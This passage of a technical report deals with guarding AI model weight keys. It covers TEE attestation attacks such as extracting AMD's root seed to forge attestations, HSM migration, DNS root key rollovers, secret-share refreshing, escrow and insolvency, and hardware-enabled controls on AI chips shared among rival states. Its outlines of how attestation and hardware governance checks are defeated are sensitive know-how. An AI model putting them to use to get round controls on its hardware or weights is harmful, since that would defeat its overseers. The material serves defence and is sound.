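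The weakness lies in the circuits that encrypt memory, so a software update can't remove it. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up some protections of its earlier PC chips so that servers could encrypt up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix was unrealistic as of 2026.

### A software attack in 2026

Data-centre operators could reasonably defend against the physical attacks by keeping strangers away from the servers. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) reports an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that needs no physical access. The attacker must control the host's software and firmware, but SEV-SNP is supposed to protect against an attacker with that control.

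AMD had designed the attestation keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger newer versions. Each chip starts with a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly, and older firmware receives a value from further along the chain:

```
root seed → ... → value for version 8 → hash → value for version 7
```

Someone who breaks into version 7 can't reverse the hash to get the value for version 8. But Shen and Qin extracted the root seed, from which anyone can calculate the values for every version. They could then forge an attestation for any firmware, including an update that fixes the flaw they had used.

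They demonstrated this only on Milan, AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD has published a security notice about the first stage of the attack. Shen and Qin's proposed fixes would change the chip's circuits or permanent boot code, so they would mainly help future processors. The cautious response is to stop accepting Milan attestations for valuable keys, even if they report the latest firmware.

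### A copied key signs as well as the original

A thief who copies an attestation key can produce signatures as valid as the chip's, so a verifier can't tell from a signature whether the key has left the chip. Sending a fresh random challenge doesn't help, because the thief can sign it immediately. Checking the certificate chain doesn't help either, because the manufacturer's certificate for the processor stays valid until someone reports the theft and the manufacturer revokes it.

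Verifiers can trust that a machine is running the measured software only if nobody has copied the attestation key, and they can't check that from the attestation. A broker that follows a signed release policy could permanently give away a data key because of one forged attestation.

### Guarded buildings

A machine's location now matters as much as what it runs. If a broker accepts any genuine processor, a thief can buy one and take as long as necessary to extract its key. Restricting the broker to machines in a guarded building means the thief has to reach one of those machines instead.

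*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs, argues that large cloud data centres offer real protection. They have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, and a physical attack would probably involve several people, any of whom might talk. But the attack is cheap and fast, so the protection depends on the site's security and the risk that a participant talks.

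The risk of losing a key also grows with the size of the fleet. If the chance that someone extracts the key from any given server in a year is 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing at least one key in a fleet of 2,000 servers is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^2000, or about 2%. One key may be all the thief needs, unless the broker detects the same processor in two places.

Guards also can't stop an attack like Shen and Qin's, which an administrator could carry out remotely, or a government that orders the operator to cooperate. The Ritual employee suggests that a US national security letter could force a chipmaker to disclose its processors' keys, while admitting that this is speculative. Such letters are demands for records, so an order for signing keys would presumably need a different legal basis. The broader concern about compelled disclosure is still reasonable if chipmakers keep the secrets.

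### Registers of machines

An ordinary attestation doesn't show who has custody of a machine. Several schemes add this information. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, it works as follows:

1. The owner reads the processor's unique identifier from a report or certificate that leads back to the manufacturer's root key.
2. The owner signs a certificate stating that the processor with this identifier belongs to it.
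3. A verifier checks the ordinary attestation, then confirms that the identifiers in the attestation and the owner's certificate match.

The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. It stops an attacker who extracts a key from a machine bought elsewhere, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to an unlisted processor. It does not protect against the use of a key stolen from a listed machine, and Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the owner's servers. A previous owner could also have extracted the key before selling the machine. For Intel processors, Sakurai suggests a factory reset when the machine enters service.

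| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider keys (VLEK) | AMD, for registered cloud providers | AMD chips only; installation relies on the chip's own attestation key |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner or its delegate | Intel chips only; no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement |
| TEE Anchor | The owner | A prototype, tested on Arm's TEE only in emulation |
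| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | People must inspect each processor |

The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register, and its planned second stage is the similarly named TPM proposal described earlier. Only the human inspections were in operation when the Ritual employee wrote the overview.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026 draft) specifies Intel's scheme. By default, an endorsement from Intel's tool lasts five years, so it could remain valid for years after somebody sells or steals the server. The draft recommends shorter periods. A factory reset gives the processor a new identity, so endorsements of the old one no longer match.

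Bronk and colleagues acknowledge that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer. Whoever controls the owner's signing key can list a server in a garage as being in a guarded data centre, so that key needs its own ceremony and quorum. The people who approve new entries should see the machines or rely on someone who has seen them.

Registers that rely on a TPM are also vulnerable at the connection between the TPM and the main processor. *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that develops the TPM standard, describes a way to protect this connection from physical attack.

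### Revocation

The TEE.fail researchers built a program that issued fake attestations signed with a genuine key. Intel added the key to its revocation lists and asked verifiers to use copies dated after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, 12 days after the research became public. The sample verification tool that came with the program still accepted the fakes because it used an old list.

A verifier that had downloaded Intel's list on 8 November and kept it for the full 30 days could have accepted the fakes until early December, almost six weeks after publication. A broker that releases weight keys should fetch a new list much more often, perhaps every hour, and stop releasing keys if it can't. The service would then depend on another connection, and losing that connection could delay a restart, but a delay does less harm than the theft of a model.

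Revocation worked here because the researchers announced what they had done, whereas a spy who extracted a key would keep it secret. The broker can look for indirect signs, such as one processor requesting keys from two places or more often than it restarts, but a careful spy may need only one request.

### Tamper response and the SL5 demands

An HSM can erase its keys when someone opens it, whereas the servers in the 2025 attacks kept running. Tamper response is easier to accept on a server than on an HSM that holds a root key, because the broker can resend the data key to a server wiped by a false alarm. If false alarms wipe every HSM that holds the root key, the custodians have to rebuild the key from backups.

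The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would extend this protection to AI accelerators, and not just to the component that stores their keys. The computing cores and memory would need it too, because the weights are unencrypted there. The draft has several other demands that bear on the hardware premises:

- The accelerator controls its own memory isolation. It blocks the host's access before decrypting data and encrypts the data again before restoring access.
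- Accelerators verify each other's identity and encrypt all traffic between them.
- Chipmakers protect against tampering during design, manufacture and assembly, since a backdoor added there could bypass everything else.
- Before accepting a delivery, the buyer tests a sample to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, attestations verify, and the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware.

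Current chips fall short, partly because manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a TEE in the main processor, and TEE.fail makes that dependence look worse because the researchers broke the attestation of such a TEE. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require trusting the main processor. They also warn buyers to negotiate security features before a chip's design is final, because nobody can add them afterwards.

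The sample tests would catch a feature that doesn't work, but not a hidden one that an attacker can activate later. The draft also proposes identity keys that the factory embeds in fuses, tiny permanent switches in the chip, and calls the identity "unforgeable". That is true only if nobody copied the key at the factory or can extract it later. The AMD seed that Shen and Qin extracted was also stored in fuses.

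*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that international agreements on AI should ensure inspectors can detect hardware tampering, much as they do at nuclear sites, which is a more modest goal than making tampering impossible. Detection makes sense for claims about training or chip use, because other parties can respond once they discover a violation. It is not enough to protect weights, because a thief may already have the model by the time an inspector finds a broken seal.

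### Open designs

Secrecy about the design made both ROCA and the AMD flaw harder for outsiders to find. Infineon hadn't published its method for choosing primes, and Shen and Qin say that AMD doesn't publicly document how it protects the root seed. They also report that after AMD released part of its security firmware in 2023, an outside researcher found several flaws in it. Publishing a design lets people look for mistakes before attackers exploit them, though it doesn't make the design safe.

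Open designs exist for the component at the base of a chip's security. Ansari mentions two, OpenTitan and Caliptra, which other researchers have recommended for chips that enforce limits on AI computing. A buyer can read such a design but can't tell from it whether the factory built the same circuit. Checking that requires physical inspection, and some techniques destroy the chip, so inspectors can use them only on a sample.

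*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the Trustless TEE Initiative, which is working on open chips that people can inspect without destroying them. Its signing-chip project alone is due to take four years. Rival governments might also design chips jointly, but they would face the same problem of checking what the factory made.

### Two suppliers in series

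The SL5 draft puts encryption devices in series between sites and requires each one to be validated to at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3. It also requires them to come from different suppliers, following the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two".

A developer could apply the same idea to weight keys. HSMs from two suppliers each generate a random string, and a loader inside a TEE combines the strings into the data key, as in the two-custodian split described earlier. A flaw in one HSM is then not enough to reveal the key.

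Suppose each HSM has a 2% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both HSMs have one is 0.04%. But if a tenth of each HSM's risk comes from a component they share, the chance rises to about 0.23%, and most of that comes from the shared component. The ROCA flaw affected products from many companies because they contained the same Infineon chips. The SL5 draft defines different suppliers as different companies producing the encryptors, so two devices with the same chip inside could satisfy the rule. Buyers need to ask who made the security chip and the cryptographic library in each device, as well as who sells it.

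Apple's requirement for two independent roots of trust on Google Cloud follows the same principle for attestation. TEE.fail adds the condition that both attestations must be shown to come from the same machine. Otherwise an attacker can pair a forged attestation from one supplier's chip with a genuine one from a chip in another machine.

Using two suppliers also creates two ways to lose the weights, so the developer needs backups of the keys in both HSMs. The protection ends when the loader combines the strings.

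## Handing over, replacing and destroying keys

A root key can outlast the people who guard it and the devices that hold it. In October 2026, IANA stopped using a DNS root key that it had signed with for eight years. IANA's list of ceremonies showed 18 replacements of volunteers between 2010 and July 2025, 13 of them since 2022.

The owner of a key will eventually change custodians, move the key to new hardware, replace it, or hand control to another organisation. In each case, anyone who had access before may keep some of that access.

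| Operation | Does the key change? | What the old holder may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a custodian | No | A copy of the old share, which still works with t − 1 others |
| Moving the key to another device | No | A working key in the old device and its backups |
| Replacing the key | Yes | The old key, which opens everything encrypted with it and signs statements that pass until verifiers reject it |
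| Transferring authority | Only if the new organisation replaces it | Every key, share and copy of the weights that nobody erased |

### When a custodian leaves

In February 2025 IANA replaced Crypto Officers 3 and 4 at its El Segundo site. An officer's departure carries little risk, because an officer who had secretly copied the box key would still need to get into the building to use it.

Handover is harder when custodians take plain Shamir shares home. If a departing custodian passes a share to a successor, both may then know it. Once three of the original custodians in a 3-of-5 scheme have left this way, they could rebuild the key together without any current custodian.

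The remedy is to give everyone new shares of the same key. In 1995 Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, in *Proactive Secret Sharing*, described how custodians can do this without assembling the key. In a 3-of-5 scheme:

1. Each custodian picks a random polynomial of degree 2 whose constant term is zero.
2. Each privately sends every other custodian the value of that polynomial at the recipient's number.
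3. Each adds the values received, and the matching value of their own polynomial, to their old share. The total is the new share.
4. Each erases the old share and everything else used in the calculation.

The key is the constant term of the sharing polynomial, so adding polynomials with a constant term of zero leaves it alone and changes the rest. In the toy example from earlier, where the key is 13, suppose the five new polynomials add up to 2x + x²:

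```
custodian        1    2    3    4    5
old share        8    7   10    0   11
value added      3    8   15    7    1
new share       11   15    8    7   12     (mod 17)
```

Custodians 1, 2 and 3 still get the right key, because 3·11 − 3·15 + 8 = −4, which is 13 modulo 17. A thief who combines old shares 1 and 2 with new share 3 gets 11 and learns nothing about the key.

But any three old shares still give 13, so at least three of the five custodians must erase theirs. If a thief already has a copy of one custodian's old share, at least three of the other four must erase theirs. They must also erase the values from step 2, since someone with an old share and the values added to it can calculate the new share. Herzberg and colleagues count a custodian whose machine is compromised during the update as compromised both before and after it.

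At the 5% annual risk per share used earlier, a 3-of-5 scheme has an 8% chance of compromise over five years if its shares are never refreshed. Refreshing them every year cuts this to about 0.6%, if everyone erases the old shares and the leaks are independent.

A custodian who cheats in step 1 by choosing a constant term other than zero changes the key to a useless number. The published commitments described earlier expose this, because the commitment to zero is always 1. For a weight key, the custodians should still test the new shares in an HSM before erasing the old ones.

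Erasure is difficult, and proving it is more difficult still, because flash memory and automatic backups can keep data that a user has deleted. *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures* (Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues, 2026) notes that refreshing shares without erasure is impossible on ordinary computers, and constructs a version that needs quantum computers. Custodians who keep their shares on cards can more simply meet, test the new cards and shred the old ones in front of witnesses.

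### Passing the shares to a new group

Refreshing keeps the same custodians' positions and the same quorum, while resharing can change both. In resharing, each of t old custodians treats their share as a secret and splits it among the new group. Each new custodian then combines the pieces they receive, using the usual weights.

Suppose custodians 1, 2 and 3 hand over to three new people, A, B and C, any two of whom should be able to act. A quorum of two needs only straight lines:

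```
                               A     B     C
custodian 1:   11 + 4x        15     2     6
custodian 2:   15 + 2x         0     2     4
custodian 3:    8 + 5x        13     1     6
3·first − 3·second + third     7     1    12     (mod 17)
```

A and B can now compute 2·7 − 1 = 13. Nobody assembled the key during the handover, but any three of the old group's five members can still rebuild it unless enough of them erase their shares. The new group can't check that they did, so if it doesn't trust the old group, it needs a new key.

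*On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Nikov, Nikova and Preneel, 2007) presents attacks on versions of both methods, so a developer shouldn't design its own protocol.

### Moving a key between devices

HSMs normally transfer keys by wrapped export. The custodians' cards load the same transfer key into both devices. The old HSM encrypts the root key with the transfer key and exports it, then the new HSM decrypts it internally and displays a check value. Both devices hold a working copy of the root key until the new one passes a test decryption and the owner wipes the old one and destroys its backups.

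Moving a key to a new hardware security module (HSM) may fail if the old and new devices come from different manufacturers. Some HSMs exchange keys only with other models from the same company. Others use their own file format, or allow export only if the owner permitted it when generating the key. The restrictions attached to a key may also be lost in the transfer, so a key that could not be exported from the old device could become exportable from the new one.

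On 13 April 2023, IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* announced that the manufacturer of the Keyper HSMs IANA used was leaving the business without a successor product. The devices could not transfer keys to another vendor's HSM. IANA still generated a new root key, KSK-2023, two weeks later, because it would have had fewer options without one.

*Root Zone KSK Rollover and HSM Update* (Mitchell, July 2023) explained that IANA was withholding the new key from its published trust anchor files. IANA would probably abandon the key but would keep it in case finding new hardware took too long.

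ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) reports that ICANN chose an HSM from Thales, ending the search. The old keys couldn't be moved to the new hardware, so IANA generated KSK-2024 on it. IANA abandoned KSK-2023, which never signed anything in production. This wasted some work at two ceremonies, but resolver operators didn't have to do anything.

The old HSMs had the highest rating under FIPS 140-2, Level 4, but ICANN expected the new ones to be validated only to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3. ICANN argued that it would respond to a break-in the same way at either level. Its plan says in one place that staff can copy a set of the custodians' cards at any time, but in another that they can't do so later. A developer planning a similar move should first test on a spare device whether cards can be copied later, because that determines who has to attend.

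Verisign, which signs the root zone daily, had the same supplier but could switch more easily because it already replaces its zone signing key every quarter. According to *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (Wessels, 2025), Verisign planned to start signing with a Thales HSM on 1 July 2025 and to keep the previous key published for 80 days instead of the usual 10, so that it could switch back.

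A developer can avoid depending on one vendor by making its weight root key exportable, but then a thief who obtains the transfer key can export the root key too. Alternatively, the developer can leave the old root key in place, generate a new one in the new HSM, and have the old HSM re-encrypt each wrapping key for the new device. This works only if the old HSM allows that re-encryption, so the developer should test the procedure before any real weights depend on it.

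### Rolling the DNS root key

IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the history of all four keys. The deletion dates come from its ceremony list.

| Key | Generated | Signed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSK-2010 | 16 June 2010 | 15 July 2010 to 11 October 2018 | Revoked in January 2019, deleted that May and August |
| KSK-2017 | 27 October 2016 | 11 October 2018 to 11 October 2026 | Still trusted; revocation due on 11 January 2027 |
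| KSK-2023 | 27 April 2023 | Never | Abandoned |
| KSK-2024 | 26 April 2024 | Since 11 October 2026 | Active |

Generating the new key took a day, and the rest of the time went into getting its public half to every resolver that checks DNSSEC signatures. IANA added KSK-2024 to the root zone on 11 January 2025, 21 months before it began signing. Many resolvers learn new root keys automatically, but APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) quotes a rule that they must wait at least 30 days before trusting one. The wait matters if a thief uses a stolen current key to introduce their own. If a resolver sees the genuine key set again during those 30 days, without the thief's key, it restarts the wait.

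According to LACNIC, Duane Wessels of Verisign found that about 90% of resolvers had accepted KSK-2024 after the first month. The other 20 months were for the remaining resolvers, which may need a software update or someone to edit a file.

Data on how many resolvers have the new key can be misleading. IANA's first rollover was due in October 2017, but ICANN postponed it when new data suggested that too many resolvers had only the old key. BTW Media reports that the data later proved to have quality problems. Postponing was still reasonable, since the old key worked and a delay did much less harm than cutting off users would have.

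IANA again prepared for problems. Its logs from the August 2026 ceremony list four alternative sets of signatures for the coming quarter: one for switching to the new key, one for staying with the old key, and two for backing out. Operators could therefore have reversed the switch without calling the custodians back.

They didn't need to. The switch happened at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026, and four days later ICANN announced that it had gone as planned. JPRS adds that ICANN was assessing reports that some systems had been affected.

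A thief with a copy of the old key, KSK-2017, could sign a false root zone that resolvers would accept until they process the key's revocation in January. Some resolvers will probably go on trusting the key for years, since CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* reports that quite a few still trusted KSK-2010 long after its revocation. The owner can't fix other people's resolvers, but it can destroy the private key so that nobody can steal it later.

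Destroying a key is a separate step from destroying old hardware. IANA destroyed two HSMs in Culpeper in April, at *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026), and two more in El Segundo in August. It published certificates of destruction for all four. KSK-2017 was still stored in newer Keyper devices. ICANN plans to destroy that key, the abandoned KSK-2023 and the remaining Keypers in the second and third quarters of 2027.

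### The Microsoft key that nobody retired

In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts and had meant to retire it in March 2021.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, investigated the intrusion and published its findings in 2024. Microsoft had been replacing its consumer signing keys by hand. It stopped in 2021, after a replacement contributed to a major outage, and had no automatic warning about keys that were too old. A second flaw, which let Microsoft's business email accept tokens signed with the consumer key, made the damage much worse. The State Department discovered the intrusion. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key.

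If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule and its servers had rejected it from then on, the stolen copy would have been useless in 2023. A company that starts signing with a new key but still accepts the old one gains almost no protection against a thief who has copied the old key.

Microsoft's reason for stopping key replacement is easy to understand, since everyone notices an outage and an old key causes no trouble until someone steals it. IANA addresses the same fear of outages with back-out signatures, which make a replacement reversible. The closest parallel at an AI developer is probably a key like the one Anthropic's build server uses to sign the programs that may handle decrypted weights. Every loader needs an expiry date for that key, and someone has to be warned well before that date.

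### Replacing keys for weights

Replacing a wrapping key takes little computing. With 5,000 data keys, the HSM has to decrypt and re-encrypt 160 kilobytes. To replace a data key, a trusted machine must decrypt and re-encrypt the whole file. At one gigabyte per second, this takes 33 minutes for a 2-terabyte model and about 28 hours of machine time for 50 copies. A frontier developer has enough computing power for this. It is harder to find every copy, especially the backups on disconnected drives, and to keep the service running while some machines have the old file and others the new one.

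Rewrapping the data keys under a new wrapping key leaves the data keys themselves unchanged. A thief who has the old wrapping key and an old wrapped data key can therefore still open the current file.

| What the thief has | Useful response | What the thief keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Too few shares for a quorum | Refresh the shares | Useless shares, if enough custodians erase theirs |
| A wrapping key, but no wrapped data keys | Rewrap, and delete every old wrapped copy | A key that opens nothing |
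| A wrapping key and wrapped data keys | Re-encrypt the files with new data keys | Any old encrypted file already copied |
| Decrypted weights | None involving keys | The model |

The developer usually won't know which row applies. If someone may have used a wrapping key without permission, it is safer to assume they also copied the wrapped data keys, which are small and often stored next to the weights. When no misuse is suspected, routine rewrapping once a year limits how long a future thief can use one wrapping key and gives the staff practice.

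### Erasing weights by destroying their keys

A developer that wants to delete a model can destroy the key instead of overwriting terabytes. This also works on copies the developer can't reach, such as an old tape or a file that a thief took without the key. If the cipher is sound, those copies become permanently unreadable.

It works only if nobody can recover the data key from anywhere. The developer has to deal with:

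- every wrapped copy of the data key, or every copy of a key that can unwrap it
- backups, custodians' shares and spare HSMs
- loaders and brokers that still have the key in memory
- unencrypted weights in accelerators, on researchers' computers and in checkpoints, the snapshots saved during training
- compressed or fine-tuned versions stored under other keys

If each model has its own wrapping key, the developer can destroy one model's key without affecting the others. Destroying the root key would make every model's encrypted weights unreadable.

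A certificate of destruction for an HSM covers only that device. IANA destroyed its four HSMs in 2026, but the key they were bought to protect continued to sign the root zone until October. For weights, such a certificate is convincing only alongside a complete list, kept since the key was created, of all encrypted and unencrypted copies.

### Escrow, sale and insolvency

An owner who wants another organisation to gain access can use escrow, in which a third party keeps a key, or a share of one, and releases it under agreed conditions. A hospital that depends on a model might ask for this in case the developer closes.

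An escrow agent with the whole key and access to the encrypted file can open it at any time. Giving the agent and the hospital one share each of a 2-of-2 backup key prevents this, but losing either share makes the backup key unusable. The hospital also needs the encrypted file, the loader and somewhere to run the model. If the developer issues a new version and forgets to update the escrow, the hospital will find out only when it needs the escrowed copy. The parties should rehearse a release every year, using a test file instead of the real weights. Escrow is hard to justify at SL5, where RAND's benchmark allows no system for retrieving keys.

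Insolvency can break custody without any attack. Custodians who are employees lose their jobs, the cloud provider deletes storage that nobody pays for, and the contract for the HSMs lapses. An insolvency administrator, whose duty is to creditors, may regard the weights as the company's most valuable asset and sell them to the highest bidder. Custodians who destroy the key to prevent a dangerous sale could be destroying property that belongs to the creditors.

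The developer needs to decide, while it is still solvent, who will pay for storage and HSMs for the first few months of insolvency, who can instruct the custodians, which buyers are unacceptable, and whether anyone may order the keys destroyed. The last two decisions need legal advice and possibly a regulator's support. In the United States, for example, courts often refuse to enforce contract terms that take effect only because a company has gone bankrupt.

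A buyer should replace every key it receives, because the seller can't prove that it kept no copy. For signing keys, the seller can sign a statement naming the buyer's new public key. Both keys remain valid while verifiers update, and then the seller revokes its own. BTW Media describes a similar sequence for certificates that show who holds internet addresses. The certificate authority runs the new key alongside the old one for at least 24 hours, reissues everything under the new key, revokes the old certificate and destroys the old private key.

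When model weights are sold, the buyer re-encrypts the files under its own keys. This protects the buyer's copies from the seller's former staff, but if the seller kept a copy of the model, the buyer can only rely on contracts, audits and the courts.

### Replacing algorithms before quantum computers arrive

The DNS root will have to change keys again. KSK-2024 uses RSA, like its predecessors, and a large quantum computer could break it. The main DNSSEC algorithms that ICANN listed for the new HSMs in 2024 were RSA and two elliptic-curve methods, all of which such a computer could break. The next change could therefore require new firmware or new devices as well as a new key.

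IANA aims for a rollover every three years. At that pace, the switches after 2026 would come in 2029, 2032 and 2035, the year by which NIST plans to disallow the vulnerable algorithms. Changing the algorithm is harder than changing the key because every resolver needs software that can verify the new signatures. In early 2026 ICANN consulted on a plan to change the root key's algorithm. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) reports 12 submissions, ranging from broad support to technical concerns.

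A developer guarding weights has an easier start because it can keep its 256-bit symmetric data keys and root keys. It still has to find where public-key methods protect or release those keys, and replace those methods in the right order.

Encryption comes first because someone may already have recorded a broker sending a data key to a loader under a quantum-vulnerable method. Switching the broker to ML-KEM protects only later exchanges, so the developer also has to re-encrypt the file under a new data key. Even then, a thief who already has both the old file and the recording can decrypt that file if a capable quantum computer becomes available. A recorded exchange can also undo an erasure, because it contains another copy of the data key.

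Replacing signature algorithms is a little less urgent, since a quantum computer built in 2035 can't forge an attestation that a broker already checked in 2027. But a manufacturer may have built its root public key into a chip's permanent boot code, which can't be updated. A developer buying accelerators to use for five or more years should ask now which signature algorithm their boot code accepts.

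During the transition, many systems will use an old and a new method together. For encryption, the two sides derive one key from both exchanges, so a thief has to break both. For signatures, a broker that requires both on a release policy is at least as secure as one that requires only the stronger signature. But if the broker accepts either one to keep old equipment working, an attacker only has to forge the weaker signature.

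## Keys held jointly by parties that do not trust each other

In every procedure described so far, one organization, either a developer or IANA, picks the custodians, buys the hardware and decides what the quorum is for. When two rival companies or five governments share control, no party can make those choices for the others. Each may want to read what the others are protecting, block uses of the key that help them, or forge their approval. None will readily accept an HSM that a rival supplied.

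Plain Shamir sharing requires the parties to agree on whose machine splits and reassembles the key, so it doesn't solve the problem of joint custody between parties that distrust each other. Most proposals instead keep the key inside a chip and give each party some control over what the chip does.

### A key made from everyone's input

Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2022), in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs*, describe an experimental version of an AI accelerator from the chipmaker Graphcore. Several organisations can use it to train a model together without showing each other their data. Suppose two hospitals supply scans and a developer supplies the model code:

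1. All three review the training script. Each compiles it separately, and they check that they got the same program.
2. Each encrypts its own contribution under its own data key and uploads it.
3. A security controller beside the accelerator signs an attestation that covers the program, the participants' certificates and the list of parties who will receive the finished model.
4. Each participant checks the attestation. It then sends the controller its data key and a secret random number, encrypted so that only the controller can read them.
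5. The controller feeds all three random numbers into a key derivation function, which works much like a hash, and training begins.

```
checkpoint key = KDF(number A, number B, number C, "checkpoint")
model key      = KDF(number A, number B, number C, "model")
```

Both keys are new and unpredictable if at least one participant is honest. Even if the developer and one hospital pool their numbers, they can't compute either key without the other hospital's number. Nobody can steer the result by choosing last, because nobody sees the others' numbers.

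The controller needs all the participants' original numbers to resume training from a saved checkpoint, so any participant can prevent it by withholding its own. After training, the participants can exchange their numbers and compute the finished model's key themselves, or the controller can send the key directly to the recipients listed in the attestation. If the controller sends it, every participant has consented in advance, and a hospital that changes its mind after training can't withdraw its consent. Each hospital should therefore read the list of recipients as carefully as it reads the program.

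Checkpoints need all three numbers, so losing any one would make them unreadable, as with the IACR's 3-of-3 election key, though each participant can at least back up its own number without asking anyone. Vaswani and colleagues also don't try to guarantee that the job finishes, so whoever runs the server can stop it. On the prototype, someone with physical access could read keys as they travel from the controller to the accelerator. The proposed fix is to build the controller into the accelerator chip in a later generation. Even then, all the participants would have to trust Graphcore's hardware and its certificates, which is reasonable for two hospitals but less so for two governments.

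### Testing a secret model with secret questions

An organization that tests AI models wants to keep its questions secret, because a developer who sees them can train on them, even by accident. The developer, in turn, doesn't want to hand over the model's weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which neither side had to show the other what it was protecting. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, supplied unused questions from a benchmark on hazards such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private set of questions.

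In this arrangement, two parties send their secrets to a trusted execution environment (TEE) instead of sharing a key. Each party checks the TEE's attestation before sending its secrets over an encrypted connection. The TEE runs a piece of code only when both parties have approved it, and they agree beforehand on who gets the result.

Approval is harder when the code is secret too. The method lets a party black out parts of its code if those parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The other party can then be fairly confident that its secrets won't leak through the hidden code, even without knowing what that code does.

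One of the parties has to host the machine, and its physical access could let it read the other side's data or fake a result. According to Trask and colleagues, the host would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to do either, and its only special privilege is to switch the machine off. But the pilot used Intel's TDX, one of the systems that the TEE.fail attack broke, and that attack needs physical access to the server but no help from Intel. A host who expects a bad score can also stop the test and blame a fault, so the parties should agree beforehand on what happens after an interrupted run.

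In the pilot, Google owned the model, hosted the machine, and signed and verified the attestations, so AVERI relied on Google for part of the evidence that Google couldn't see the questions. Some of Gemini's code also used proprietary functions that AVERI could neither inspect nor restrict to the agreed list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the operating system builds either. Moving the test to a neutral host would reduce the dependence on Google, but Google would then risk the host attacking the hardware to get the weights.

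Two organisations with a contract and a common interest in the result can tolerate such gaps. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay these tests more than computing power does. Rival states have no court to enforce a contract between them, and they have more reason to cheat.

### Chips that answer to several governments

The most detailed proposals for states come from three reports published in April 2025. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, openly designed chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions would pass through the guarantee processor, which could sign claims about how the AI chip was used or enforce rules, for instance by blocking the training of a model above a certain size until the model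 passes a safety test. If someone opened the enclosure, the device, known as a FlexHEG, would erase its keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

FlexHEGs could also hold keys to weights. One state could encrypt a model so that only particular devices in another state can run it. The second state would get private access that the first can't revoke, and the first would know that the second can't copy the model or remove its safeguards, as long as the devices remain secure.

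The proposals involve three kinds of signing key:

| Key | Who would hold it | What a signature does |
|---|---|---|
| Device key | The guarantee processor | Backs a claim about what the chip did |
| Update keys | Each approving state has its own | Counts as one vote for new rules or software |
| Licence keys | One or more governments | Lets a device go on running for a limited time |

The factory would build the states' public update keys into each guarantee processor. *Part II* of the series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the procedure for checking an update. The processor hashes the new software and checks the signatures one by one. It ignores signers who aren't on its list and counts each state only once. It accepts the update once it has found enough valid signatures. The number required can depend on the change, with a large majority for new software and a smaller one for adjusting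 a limit within a set range.

These are separate signatures, not a threshold signature like FROST's. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) also uses separate signatures, for robot software that a manufacturer, a customer and a regulator must all approve. Its objection to FROST is that the signers would have to take part in an interactive protocol. Separate keys also let each rival state hold its own ceremony on its own equipment.

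An update has no effect if the chip's owner doesn't install it, so the proposals use expiry dates. Each update might last three months, after which the device locks or falls back to restrictive default rules. Alternatively, the device needs a fresh licence every few months, and the licence sets the oldest software version the device may run. Licences don't require an internet connection, because an operator can carry them in on a disk or send them through a data diode.

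### Five states, three thresholds

If five states each hold one update key and a change needs t keys, any 5 − t + 1 states can block it. (*Part III* of the series (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the number needed to block as n − k, for n keys and a threshold of k, which is one too few.) The last column is based on each state having an independent 90% chance of supporting a given proposal.

| Signatures required | States that can block | States the others can overrule | Chance that the proposal passes |
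|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 59% |

States vote with their allies, which affects how many signatures a jointly held key should require. Suppose five states hold the key, and A, B and C are allied with each other but not with D or E. If three signatures are enough, the allies can sign anything without D and E, including an update that removes them from the list of signers. If four are needed, D and E can block that update together, but the allies can still remove D if they win over E. D can block an update alone only if all five must sign. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto for this reason, and their basic design requires unanimity.

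Under unanimity, the state least worried about a risk decides whether there is a rule against it. A state can also refuse to sign a repair if it has secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips, or a flaw that lets it break into other states' chips. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this could make enforced rules unacceptable to important states.

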